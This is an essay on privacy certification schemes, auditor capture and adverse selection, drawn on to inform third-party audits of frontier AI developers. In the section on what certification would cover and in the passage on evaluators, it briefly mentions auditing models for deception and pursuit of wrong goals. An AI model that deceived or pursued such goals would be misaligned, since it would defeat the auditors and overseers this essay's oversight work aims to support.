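# Lessons from privacy certification schemes for third-party audits of AI developers

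## How privacy certification works

In privacy certification, an outside organisation, the certifier, decides whether a company handles personal data according to a stated standard and issues a certificate if it does. The practice came to the web in 1997 and later spread to children's sites, data transfers between countries and European data protection law. Like websites then, the companies that build the most capable AI systems now make promises that outsiders cannot check, because the evidence is inside the company. Can an outside certifier make these companies' safety claims credible, given how certification worked for privacy?

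Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent experts with deep access to confidential information could audit AI developers. They think publishing more information would not be enough, because developers have good reason to keep many of the relevant details secret and it takes an expert to interpret them. They also warn that auditing could "devolve into a checkbox exercise". Privacy certification provides nearly thirty years of evidence about that risk.

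### Certification, audit, assessment and self-certification

Suppose a photo-sharing company promises to erase a user's pictures within thirty days of a request. It could self-certify by declaring, on its website or to a government office, that it meets a published privacy standard. Nobody outside the company inspects its servers first, so readers have to trust the declaration, though a false one can bring legal trouble.

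In an audit, an independent examiner gathers evidence and reports whether something meets a stated standard. *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* (Faveri and Auld, 2023) takes the basic attributes of an audit from Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997): independence from the matter under audit, technical work to gather evidence, a view based on that evidence, and a clearly defined object. An auditor of the photo app might open fifty test accounts and request deletion. A month later, the auditor would search the company's databases and backups and report how many accounts still had pictures stored.

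An audit also cannot establish anything beyond its defined object. Faveri and Auld give the example of the Rana Plaza factory, whose collapse in 2013 killed 1,134 workers. TÜV India had audited the factory against a code of conduct on social compliance, but that code did not cover the building's structural integrity. Similarly, a flawless audit of deletion would not show whether the photo app sells its users' locations.

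The certifier reviews the evidence and decides whether to issue a certificate, often with a seal that the company shows to the public. The evidence may come from a full audit or from a questionnaire that the company filled in itself, and the seal can look the same in both cases.

Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" for any activity that evaluates or verifies something, including an audit. In orders from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, the word means a periodic outside review of a company's privacy program, which may require less evidence than an audit. For example, a reviewer of the photo app might read the deletion procedure and accept a manager's statement that the engineers follow it.

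### The five steps of a scheme

A certification scheme has five steps: a standard, an application, the gathering of evidence, a decision and continuing checks. The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) system, which a group of governments runs for companies that send personal data abroad, is a useful example because the governments have published the procedure in detail. Its certifiers are called accountability agents, and governments must recognise them before they can certify anyone.

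Certification starts with a standard, and who writes it varies by scheme. In the CBPR system, the governments write it together. The Global CBPR Forum's *Global Forum Assembly (GFA) Chair Annual Report* (2026) lists 50 program requirements, rising to 57 in April 2027 with changes in areas including risk assessment, breach notification and children's data. The Forum's *Policies, Rules and Guidelines* (2024) let an accountability agent require more of a company than this, but not less. For the first website seals, the certifiers wrote their own standards. *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999), an FTC staff report to Congress, traces the leading seals' requirements to guidelines from the Online Privacy Alliance, a coalition of more than eighty online companies and trade associations. Under European law, a scheme owner drafts the criteria and a public data protection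 authority approves them.

To apply under the CBPR rules, the company then picks an accountability agent that operates in the jurisdiction where the company mainly resides. The Global CBPR Forum's *Accountability Agents* page lists five for the United States. The agent sends a questionnaire, which the company uses to assess its own policies and practices against the requirements. The company may revise its policies during this assessment.

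At the third step, the agent confidentially reviews the answers and any supporting documents. The rules allow for follow-up questions and requests for more documents. The evidence therefore starts with the company's own account, and schemes differ a good deal in how far the certifier goes beyond it. TRUSTe, the oldest website certifier, used scanning software, client interviews, documents and manual website tests, according to the FTC's 2015 complaint *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*. In the CPA WebTrust seal program, which American and Canadian accounting bodies announced in 1997, certified public accountants conducted quarterly audits.

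The accountability agent decides whether to certify a company. Governments approve the agent beforehand but do not countersign its certificates. The Forum lists each certified company in a public directory, with the certificate's scope, its expiry date, the agent that granted it and the authority that can enforce it. Scope matters because the company has to apply the rules only to the personal data that its certificate covers. The company must also publicly commit to comply, and regulators can enforce that commitment.

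A certificate describes a company as it was on the day it was certified. The photo app may later start to show targeted advertisements or change owners, so the scheme needs a way to detect such changes. Schemes usually rely on recertification, a repeat review to decide whether the certificate stays valid. TRUSTe promised to do this every year, which later led to FTC charges against it. Schemes also learn about changes from complaints. A user who is not satisfied with a CBPR-certified company's response can complain to the accountability agent, and then to a government privacy authority.

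### The FTC's power over deceptive claims

For American companies, much of the legal force behind a seal comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive practices in commerce. If the photo app publishes its thirty-day promise and keeps the pictures for a year, it may have deceived its users, and the FTC can seek an injunction and redress. The agency announced its first Internet privacy case in 1998, charging that the website GeoCities had misrepresented why it collected personal information from adults and children.

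This power has a large gap. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) told Congress that the agency generally could not require a firm to adopt a privacy policy, or to follow fair information practices on sites not directed at children. A company that made no privacy promises therefore faced little risk of FTC action. A seal closes part of the gap because a company that displays one publicly claims to meet the program's standard, and the FTC can act if that claim is false.

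The same reasoning applies to the certifier. An accountability agent that lets its name appear on the list of recognised agents represents that it meets the recognition criteria. According to the Global CBPR Forum's *Domestic Laws and Regulations Applicable to Accountability Agent Activities* (2025), an agent within the FTC's jurisdiction that falls short of those criteria may itself have violated Section 5.

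### The schemes

Website seals were the earliest of these schemes. The CommerceNet Consortium and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, founded TRUSTe as a non-profit organisation. It opened on June 10, 1997, and became a for-profit company in July 2008. BBBOnLine, a subsidiary of the Council of Better Business Bureaus, launched its privacy seal in March 1999. Any online business could apply if it posted a privacy policy and accepted monitoring and a complaints procedure. Neither seal changed a company's position under any statute. The seals were commercially valuable because they gave customers confidence, and their legal weight came from Section 5 of the FTC Act.

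The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of October 1998 gave privacy certification for children's sites a basis in law. It requires sites for children under 13, and sites that knowingly collect such children's data, to notify parents and obtain their verifiable consent. The act also lets industry groups and other organisations run safe harbor programs. An organisation writes its own guidelines and submits them to the FTC, which must act on the request within 180 days. Once the guidelines are approved, operators that COPPA covers can join the program. Under the rule that the FTC proposed in 1999, members might face the program's own review and discipline instead of a formal FTC investigation, a legal advantage that ordinary privacy seals lacked. In return, according to JD Supra's *FTC Approves Another COPPA Safe Harbor*, a program must review each member's information practices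 every year, discipline members that break the guidelines and resolve consumers' complaints. The FTC's *COPPA Final Rule* (2025) adds a requirement that each program provide a list of the operators and websites it has certified. The amended rule has been in full effect since April 22, 2026, according to Dupree's *COPPA's Amended Rule Is Now In Full Effect* (2026).

The US-EU Safe Harbor relied on self-certification. European law restricted the transfer of personal data to countries without adequate protection. From 2000, an American company under the jurisdiction of the FTC or the Department of Transportation could declare each year to the US Department of Commerce that it followed agreed privacy principles, and European firms could then lawfully send it data. No outside certifier had to approve the declaration, though a company could hire one to help, and TRUSTe offered a program for this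 from 2002. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the arrangement in October 2015.

Leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific Rim economies, endorsed the original Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) in 2011, according to APEC's *About CBPRs*, and the United States joined in July 2012. In 2022 the participating economies set up the separate Global CBPR Forum to extend the system beyond the region, and it launched its certifications in June 2025. Only businesses can apply, and in the spring of 2025, according to the Forum's *About the Global CBPR System*, they had to have headquarters in Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Chinese Taipei or the United States. A certificate does not replace any duty under domestic law, but some jurisdictions, including Japan and Singapore, accept it as a legal mechanism for sending personal data abroad.

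The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, provides for certification in Articles 42 and 43. Paolo Guarda and Razmik Vardanian describe the procedure in the Comparative Law Review (2024). Either an accredited private body or a national supervisory authority can issue certificates, but Guarda and Vardanian advise against using the authority because it must also police the certificates. Companies that control personal data, or process it for others, may apply. A certificate covers a processing operation, so the photo company could certify how it stores pictures and leave out its advertising business. A certificate lasts at most three years, and a certifier's accreditation lasts at most five. Participation is voluntary, and a certificate helps a company demonstrate compliance but does not release it from any duty under the regulation.

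Unlike the schemes above, reviews under FTC orders are not voluntary. When the FTC accuses a company of deceiving its users, the two sides often settle, and the settlement becomes a binding order. The GeoCities order of 1999 required a prominent privacy notice and a system for parental consent. Later orders added an outside reviewer. Google in 2011 and Facebook in 2012 each agreed to hire an independent professional to assess its privacy program every two years for twenty years. The assessor writes a report for the FTC and does not issue a public seal. A company that violates such an order risks civil penalties, which a first deception under Section 5 does not ordinarily carry.

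### Why the FTC backed private seals in 1999

Privacy seals became important in the United States partly because the country had no general privacy law, and in 1999 the FTC chose not to ask for one. Its 1998 survey covered more than 1,400 commercial websites. In the main sample, 92% collected personal information and 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it. The agency asked Congress for a law to protect children's privacy, which became COPPA, but gave industry more time to address adults' privacy. It planned to judge progress by four principles: notice of what a site collects, choice over further uses, access to one's own data, and security.

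In July 1999 the commissioners told Congress that general legislation was "not appropriate at this time", partly because the Internet was changing so rapidly. Landesberg and Mazzarella call self-regulation "the least intrusive and most efficient means" to fair practices under those conditions. The commissioners also believed that privacy served companies' own interests, since worried consumers bought less online, and they could point to IBM, Microsoft and Disney, which had announced that they would stop advertising on sites without fair information practices. Privacy disclosures had also become more common. Mary Culnan of Georgetown University found at least one on 66% of a sample of busy sites, although she had drawn her sample differently from the FTC's, so their results are not directly comparable. Among the 100 busiest sites the share was 93%, against 71% in the FTC's own survey of the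 most popular sites in 1998.

Much of the evidence in the same report was less favorable. Only 10% of the sites in Culnan's larger sample addressed all four principles, and a single disclosure on each was enough to qualify. Industry had paid for both of her surveys, and FTC staff did not have the underlying data. Landesberg and Mazzarella relied on the programs' own websites and public statements to describe TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. They conceded that it was too early to judge how well the seals would work as enforcement, and BBBOnLine had not yet introduced the third-party verification it had promised. The FTC thus endorsed the seals based on their design and a trend in posted policies, without evidence that a seal changed what a company did with data.

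The FTC's vote was 3-1. According to the statement it published with the result, Commissioner Sheila Anthony, who dissented in part, thought the time might be right for a federal law with minimum standards. American Banker's *FTC Chairman* reported that Representative Edward Markey gave the industry "a big fat F" at the House hearing. The FTC's chairman, Robert Pitofsky, who had given it a B+ for its efforts, replied that the programs were new and needed more time.

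After giving industry ten months to regulate itself, the FTC voted 3-2 in May 2000 to ask Congress for a general privacy law. It said that industry efforts had fallen well short and that few sites had joined a seal program. The FTC intended the se programs to supplement the law, but Congress did not pass it, and the programs continued without it.

Speed is now also an argument for private auditing of AI developers. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they do not want to depend entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and agility. Unlike the FTC in 1999, they would put the auditors under a supervisory body that could revoke their accreditation and whose standards would need government approval.

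### What certifying a frontier AI developer would cover

A frontier AI developer builds AI models at or near the limit of current capability, and a certifier would have to examine far more than its published policies. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine the models themselves, including those used only internally, for unreliable behaviour or the pursuit of wrong goals. Auditors would also examine security against the theft of models or user data, safeguards against the use of models for cyberattacks and other harm, and internal decisions, where commercial pressure may push a safety team to sign off early. The evidence would include the models' internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Because developers change their systems constantly, a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage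 and colleagues want findings to lapse once their key assumptions no longer hold. Each audit would also carry one of four assurance levels, which state how much confidence its conclusion deserves given the evidence the auditor saw. The lowest level corresponds to the best current practice in AI. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet has the technical means for such an audit.

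## Who pays and chooses the certifier

An auditor with full access to a company's systems can find a serious problem and still leave it out of the report. Who hired the auditor may affect whether that happens. The companies that displayed website seals chose and paid their own certifiers. Under this "auditee pays" model, a certifier's income depends on the companies it reviews. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI auditors who compete for developers' contracts could end up "rubber stamping", as they say financial auditors did before the 2008 crisis.

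### What capture is

An overseer is captured when it comes to serve those it oversees. Suppose a photo-sharing company pays a certifier $8,000 a year, and the certifier finds that erased pictures stay in a backup for ninety days, although the company promised to delete them within thirty. A captured certifier accepts the company's explanation that backups do not count, because it has come to see the company as a customer it must keep.

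In bribery, the company pays extra for a clean report that both sides know is false. Capture needs no secret payment, because the ordinary fee already gives the certifier a reason to be agreeable, and its staff may sincerely believe their judgements are sound. An investigator can prove a bribe by finding the payment, but can detect capture only from a pattern of decisions.

A certifier can also be lenient for honest reasons, such as a belief that companies improve faster with coaching than with punishment. In a reply to a critic, TRUSTe (2006) wrote that it would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy". Carolyn Hodge, who defended the program in the comments, called its "optimism that companies can change" both a strength and a weakness. From the outside, honest leniency looks much like capture, because both lead to few refusals and revocations. One way to tell them apart is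 to change who pays and see whether the decisions change.

A certifier that also sells advice to its clients has a different conflict, because it may have to judge its own work. Microsoft told ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, that it had enlisted the firm Kratos to guide it through its first approval under FedRAMP, the program that checks the security of cloud services for US federal agencies. Kratos then handled the annual assessments. Having someone else pay for the assessment would not remove this conflict, because a firm that designed a client's controls would still have reason to find them sound. The usual remedy is to restrict what a reviewer may sell to the companies it reviews, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 does for the auditors of American public companies.

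### The argument from fees

The case against having auditees pay has four premises. The client pays the certifier. A client that dislikes the certifier's demands can leave. The certifier earns nothing when it refuses to certify. Outsiders cannot tell a strict certificate from a lax one, so strictness brings in no extra business. If all four are true, a certifier that relaxes its standards gains clients and loses nothing, so we should expect standards to fall. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, made most of this argument about website seals and collected much of the evidence on TRUSTe.

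The first premise is true of TRUSTe, which charged websites up to $7,999 a year. But its rival BBBOnLine charged almost as much, up to $7,000, and examined applicants more closely. Edelman found BBBOnLine's members slightly more trustworthy than other sites and TRUSTe's members less trustworthy. Edelman attributes BBBOnLine's better result to the Better Business Bureau's tradition of self-regulation and its local chapters, which applicants had to join first. Client fees alone therefore don't determine how strict a certifier is. BBBOnLine later closed its privacy seal to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. The stricter certifier left the market, as the argument predicts, but its slow approval process may have mattered as much as its strictness.

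Clients could leave. Edelman rebuilt TRUSTe's old membership lists from archived web pages, and they show 1,532 certified sites in January 2002 and 1,208 a year later, a net loss of about a fifth. The lists do not record why sites left. Some may have closed or decided that the seal was not worth the money, and there is no direct evidence that any left because TRUSTe was too demanding. Fear of losing clients could still influence a certifier, but this is an inference.

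Edelman points out that TRUSTe earned a fee when it certified a site and none when it turned one away. Revoking a certificate also ended a yearly payment. TRUSTe reported two revocations in its first ten years. A program with excellent members would also revoke few certificates, so that number alone is weak evidence of lax enforcement. TRUSTe's handling of complaints is stronger evidence. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change its operations, privacy statement or practices. By Edelman's reading of TRUSTe's published reports, none led to a revocation or an on-site audit either. Many complaints about websites are surely mistaken or trivial, but it is unlikely that all 3,416 were.

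At least one set of complaints seems to have been justified. Users complained about Gratis Internet, a TRUSTe member, and TRUSTe investigated and cleared the company in 2004. Litigation by the New York Attorney General then revealed that Gratis had sold the names, email addresses, street addresses and phone numbers of 7.2 million users, in direct breach of its privacy policy. TRUSTe does not deny clearing Gratis, but says that users' complaints led it to terminate the company publicly before New York sued. Both could be true, since TRUSTe could have cleared the company in 2004 and expelled it later. If complaints did lead to the expulsion, Edelman's count of zero is incomplete, which is possible because TRUSTe's published reports had gaps.

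The fourth premise, that outsiders could not see quality, has the best support. Visitors to a website could not see what it did with their data or how TRUSTe had reviewed it. TRUSTe stopped updating its list of complaint reports in June 2004 and resumed only in spring 2006, after Edelman had circulated a draft of his article. Even the membership list was unreliable. When Edelman named FunWebProducts as a dubious member, TRUSTe replied that the site had never held a certificate and was on the list because of a database error. TRUSTe's terms and conditions also prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

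The seal still had commercial value. In TRUSTe's promotional material, one client, Realty Tracker, credited it with an increase in registrations. A company can measure this effect by showing the seal to only some visitors. The hundreds of companies that renewed every year were paying for their visitors' confidence, and a seal with lax standards inspires as much confidence as a strict one if visitors cannot tell the two apart.

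The premises hold up fairly well for TRUSTe, but the conclusion needs a correction, because TRUSTe's standards were low from the beginning rather than falling from a high level. According to a 2002 *Wired* article that Edelman cites, TRUSTe at first required only that a site have a privacy policy. Some of its later rules repeated what sites already had to do. Federal law required an unsubscribe function in commercial email, and the credit card networks required encryption of card numbers. The fees gave TRUSTe little reason to ask for more. This matters for AI auditing because Brundage and colleagues intend their lowest assurance level as a starting point. If developers choose and pay their auditors, that level could easily become permanent.

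Two of TRUSTe's founders were disappointed with it early on. In 1999 the Electronic Frontier Foundation told the FTC that it was time to move away from strict self-regulation. Esther Dyson, another co-founder, called TRUSTe "a little too corporate" and said that it lacked the "moral courage" to criticise violations. These are only opinions, but they are some evidence of a problem because founders usually have reasons to defend what they have built.

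Both spoke while TRUSTe was still a non-profit. TRUSTe also cleared Gratis well before becoming a for-profit company in 2008, so the change cannot explain its earlier leniency. A non-profit that depends on clients' fees also needs to keep its clients. Most private organisations that evaluate AI models are non-profits, according to Brundage and colleagues, and AI assessors in general are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. Non-profit status will not protect them from the pressure to keep clients if the developers' share of their funding grows large.

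### Reputation and TRUSTe's defence

Edelman argues that TRUSTe did not protect its brand. Its seal gained credibility by appearing early on well-known sites such as Microsoft and eBay, and less trustworthy members then benefited from that credibility. The standard argument is that reputation should keep a certifier honest, because visitors will learn to ignore a seal that keeps appearing on bad websites and companies will stop paying for it. The economist George Akerlof, who in 1970 described how hidden defects can ruin a market for used cars, suggested brand names as one remedy for this kind of problem. But reputation works slowly when users cannot trace the harm to its source. Someone who starts to receive junk mail seldom knows which website sold the address, let alone which certifier approved it.

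In 2006, TRUSTe said in its defence that 12% of applicants on average did not earn certification, and that every certified website had first had to change its policies, practices or pages. If accurate, these figures rule out the crudest version of the charge against TRUSTe, that it took applicants' money without reviewing them.

These figures do not show that the standard was high or that TRUSTe turned away the right companies. Refusing 12 of 100 applicants would be a perfect result if those 12 were the only unfit ones, but if 40 were unfit, at least 28 of them would have been certified. TRUSTe did not say how many of the 12% it had rejected and how many had dropped out. The other figure is just as ambiguous, since a required change could be anything from ending data sales to rewording a sentence in the privacy policy.

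Both figures also concern admission, while Edelman's evidence on complaints and revocations concerns what happened afterwards. TRUSTe said it checked on members with tools such as email seeding, in which a certifier registers test addresses with a site and monitors the email they receive. Yet some of the departures it reported followed outside criticism. Hodge, defending TRUSTe's responsiveness, wrote that certain companies were no longer in the program "because Ben [Edelman] pointed out" the problem. Her example also supports Edelman's complaint that outsiders found the violations.

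### Security certificates in 2026

In computer security, the company being audited still commonly pays the auditor. Buyers often ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives an opinion on how the supplier protects data. Some leading AI developers already hire SOC 2 auditors, according to Brundage and colleagues.

In early 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 reports and for certificates under ISO 27001, an international security standard. Delve allegedly sent its customers to audit firms that approved the evidence without real testing. If the allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on such reports, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Delve denied the allegations, saying that independent auditors gave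 the final opinions and that its supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, Delve removed substandard audit firms from its network in April and offered customers free re-audits. One of its executives admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, but the charge of fabrication remains an allegation.

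Even by its own account, Delve maintained the network of auditors. An audit firm that wanted more work therefore had to please Delve as well as the company it was auditing, and Delve's customers wanted their reports quickly. Taking the choice of auditor away from the audited company does little good if whoever chooses instead also profits when the company passes.

FedRAMP, the US government's program for authorising cloud services, is a less clear-cut case. It relies partly on outside assessors hired and paid by the companies they assess. ProPublica found that FedRAMP had authorised GCC High, a Microsoft product, to handle sensitive government data despite years of concerns about its security. But the assessors' fees cannot fully explain that decision, because it went ahead even though the government's own evaluators had reached a troubling verdict on the product in late 2024. A spokesperson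 for the agency that runs FedRAMP told ProPublica that the program now has stronger oversight.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants has told its peer reviewers, accountants who check other firms' work, to watch for quality problems as firms take on more SOC 2 work, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. The guidance doesn't measure how many reports are bad.

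### The Gujarat experiment

None of these cases can show what the same certifier would have done if someone else had paid it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a direct test of this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollutants, and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict, because the regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years, no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence.

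Before the experiment began, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the others to hire and pay their auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

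- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

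Near the end of the second year, the colleges made similar visits to a sample of plants under the old system and found that ordinary audits were often inaccurate. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

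Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported fewer passes at the plants where the pool paid them, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors. This difference is also the best available evidence for separating capture from honest leniency, since a firm that was lenient on principle should have been lenient at both kinds of plant. The Gujarat auditors' reporting responded strongly to incentives, although some psychologists had argued that auditors who are deeply involved with their clients cannot remain impartial. False reporting did not disappear. For suspended particles, 39% of the auditors' readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

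Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and the estimate shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, probably because an honest report of very high pollution was likely to have serious consequences. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was below one and a half times the limit.

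Because the researchers introduced the four parts as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. This comparison over time is weaker evidence than the random assignment, however. The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since an unmonitored auditor could keep the extra money without auditing more accurately. They also caution that the test lasted only two years and that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

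### With few auditors and few developers

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, all trained to take the same standard measurements. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, most of them at a handful of non-profits and government institutes. These organisations also specialise. For example, Apollo Research mainly tests whether models deceive, while SecureBio assesses biological risks.

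Random assignment makes little difference in such a small field. If only one organisation can assess a certain risk, a lottery will always pick it. It matters more that someone other than the developer chooses the auditor and that the developer cannot dismiss the auditor for an unwelcome finding. An independent body could meet both conditions while assigning auditors by expertise. Assignments would probably have to last several years, because an auditor needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex settings of this kind.

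A central pool works with any number of auditors, but it is fragile when only a few companies contribute. If five developers pay equal shares, any one of them can put pressure on the pool by threatening to withdraw a fifth of its funding. Contributions would have to be compulsory, or at least fixed for years in advance.

Re-checks may be the easiest part to copy. They require only a second competent team with no stake in the first team's result, and a government institute could supply one. The main difficulty is that the developer would have to preserve the exact version the first auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues report that updates during an evaluation have invalidated earlier results.

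The accuracy bonus would only partly transfer to AI audits. A second team can easily check an auditor's reading of smoke particles, or its measurement of how often a model refuses dangerous requests in a fixed test, but whether executives overruled the safety team can't be measured this way. If bonuses depended only on what a second team can measure, auditors would have reason to concentrate on those tests and neglect the company's internal decisions. Ranking four or five auditors by quartile also makes little sense, so the bonus would need a fixed accuracy threshold.

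Having few auditors could also help. Duflo and colleagues note that reputation gives auditors better incentives in concentrated markets, presumably because buyers can more easily remember which auditors made mistakes. But they add that recent American experience suggests even very concentrated markets do not keep reporting reliable without regulatory oversight. Having few clients has the opposite effect, since an auditor with five clients can hardly afford to lose one.

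### Other ways to pay for an audit

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay for its own audit. Insurers or business customers in high-stakes or regulated sectors could pay, or the money could come from a pool run by a regulator, a levy on the whole industry, or some combination of these sources. They find insurers and regulators especially promising, but do not recommend any one model yet because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

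Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they should want accurate audits, but only of the risks they cover. An insurer that covers damage up to a fixed sum has little financial reason to care about harm beyond it, and the worst AI accidents could cause damage far above any policy's limit. Insurers have also asked governments about excluding AI risks altogether, and an insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to pay for an audit of it.

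A pool of audit money run by a regulator comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. If the regulator also assigns the auditors, a lenient report no longer helps an auditor win the next contract. The regulator must then be competent enough to choose well and independent enough to resist pressure from companies that matter to the national economy. An industry levy could raise the same money, and Brundage and colleagues think even a small one might pay for many more audits. But they leave open whether an industry body or an independent entity would administer it. If developers controlled the industry body, they would collectively be choosing their own auditors again.

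Business customers have a reason to pay for audits, because they want to know whether a product is safe for them to use. Some evidence from finance suggests that it helps when the users of a rating pay for it. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where the companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The gap between the ratings was wider where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. However, a hospital or bank that buys access to an AI model has less interest in the models that a developer uses only internally. Each customer might also wait for the others to pay.

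Under some smaller reforms, the developer would still pay the auditor. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required companies to pay for ratings upfront. Under the same rule, an AI auditor would earn its fee even if it refused a certificate, though it could still lose next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contract terms stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between developers and auditors.

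Evaluators depend on developers for access to future models, no matter who pays them. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may put evaluators under implicit pressure to avoid findings that could lead developers to withdraw that access. Access would also have to be compulsory, as it was in Gujarat, where a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

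## Which companies seek a seal

An honest, well-funded certifier can still attract the less trustworthy companies. Suppose a foundation pays for every review, so the certifier has no reason to please anyone, but the certifier only reads each applicant's privacy policy. A little-known photo-sharing company sells its users' email addresses and applies for the seal because it has trouble getting visitors to register. It discloses the sales in the ninth paragraph of its policy, so it passes. A famous competitor that sells no user data doesn't apply because its users already trust it. The worse of the two companies therefore has the seal, even though the certifier treated both fairly.

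In this pattern, which economists call adverse selection, the companies that seek a certificate are worse, on average, than those that do not. Insurers worry about a similar problem, because bad drivers may want more cover than good ones. Adverse selection is not inevitable, though, and Edelman cites a study of novice drivers in France that found no sign of it.

Adverse selection affects which companies apply for a seal, and capture affects how the certifier judges them. Changing who pays the certifier may fix capture, but it won't fix a test that is too easy. A certifier can apply its standard without error and still suffer from adverse selection. *AI Certification* (2021) defines a false positive as a certificate for something that fails the specified criteria. The photo company in the example met the criteria, so its certificate was not a false positive, even though the criteria left out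 what its users cared about.

### When a seal is good news

Edelman used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to work out when a seal should reassure a visitor. Let T mean that a site is trustworthy and S that it has a seal. P(T) is the visitor's belief before seeing the seal, and P(T | S) is the belief afterwards:

P(T | S) = P(S | T) × P(T) / P(S)

The seal raises the visitor's belief only if P(S | T) is larger than P(S), the share of all sites that have the seal. That overall share is a weighted average of the shares among trustworthy and untrustworthy sites. So the condition becomes:

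P(S | T) > P(S | not T)

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites obtain it more often than untrustworthy ones. If both kinds obtain it equally often, it carries no information, and if untrustworthy sites obtain it more often, it is evidence that a site is untrustworthy. Edelman also proves that trustworthy sites obtain the seal more often exactly when certified sites are more often trustworthy than uncertified ones, which is easier to check.

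### What Edelman measured

To check it, Edelman needed to know how sites behaved, which neither their visitors nor their certifiers usually knew. He took his data from SiteAdvisor, a company that rated websites for consumers. Its software entered a new email address in each web form it found and counted the messages each address received. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed each one on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. SiteAdvisor also tested for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman compared these ratings with the member lists of TRUSTe and BBBOnLine for about half a million of the most popular sites, as ranked by a large American internet provider.

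| Group of sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe members | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Sites without the TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine members | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Sites without the BBBOnLine seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

TRUSTe's seal failed the test, because about 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones. Before looking for a seal, a visitor to one of these sites could put the odds that it was trustworthy at about 39 to 1. Seeing the TRUSTe seal should have multiplied those odds by 0.17/0.38, or about 0.45, lowering them to about 17 to 1. Most sites with the seal were still trustworthy, but seeing it would have made a well-informed visitor more careful.

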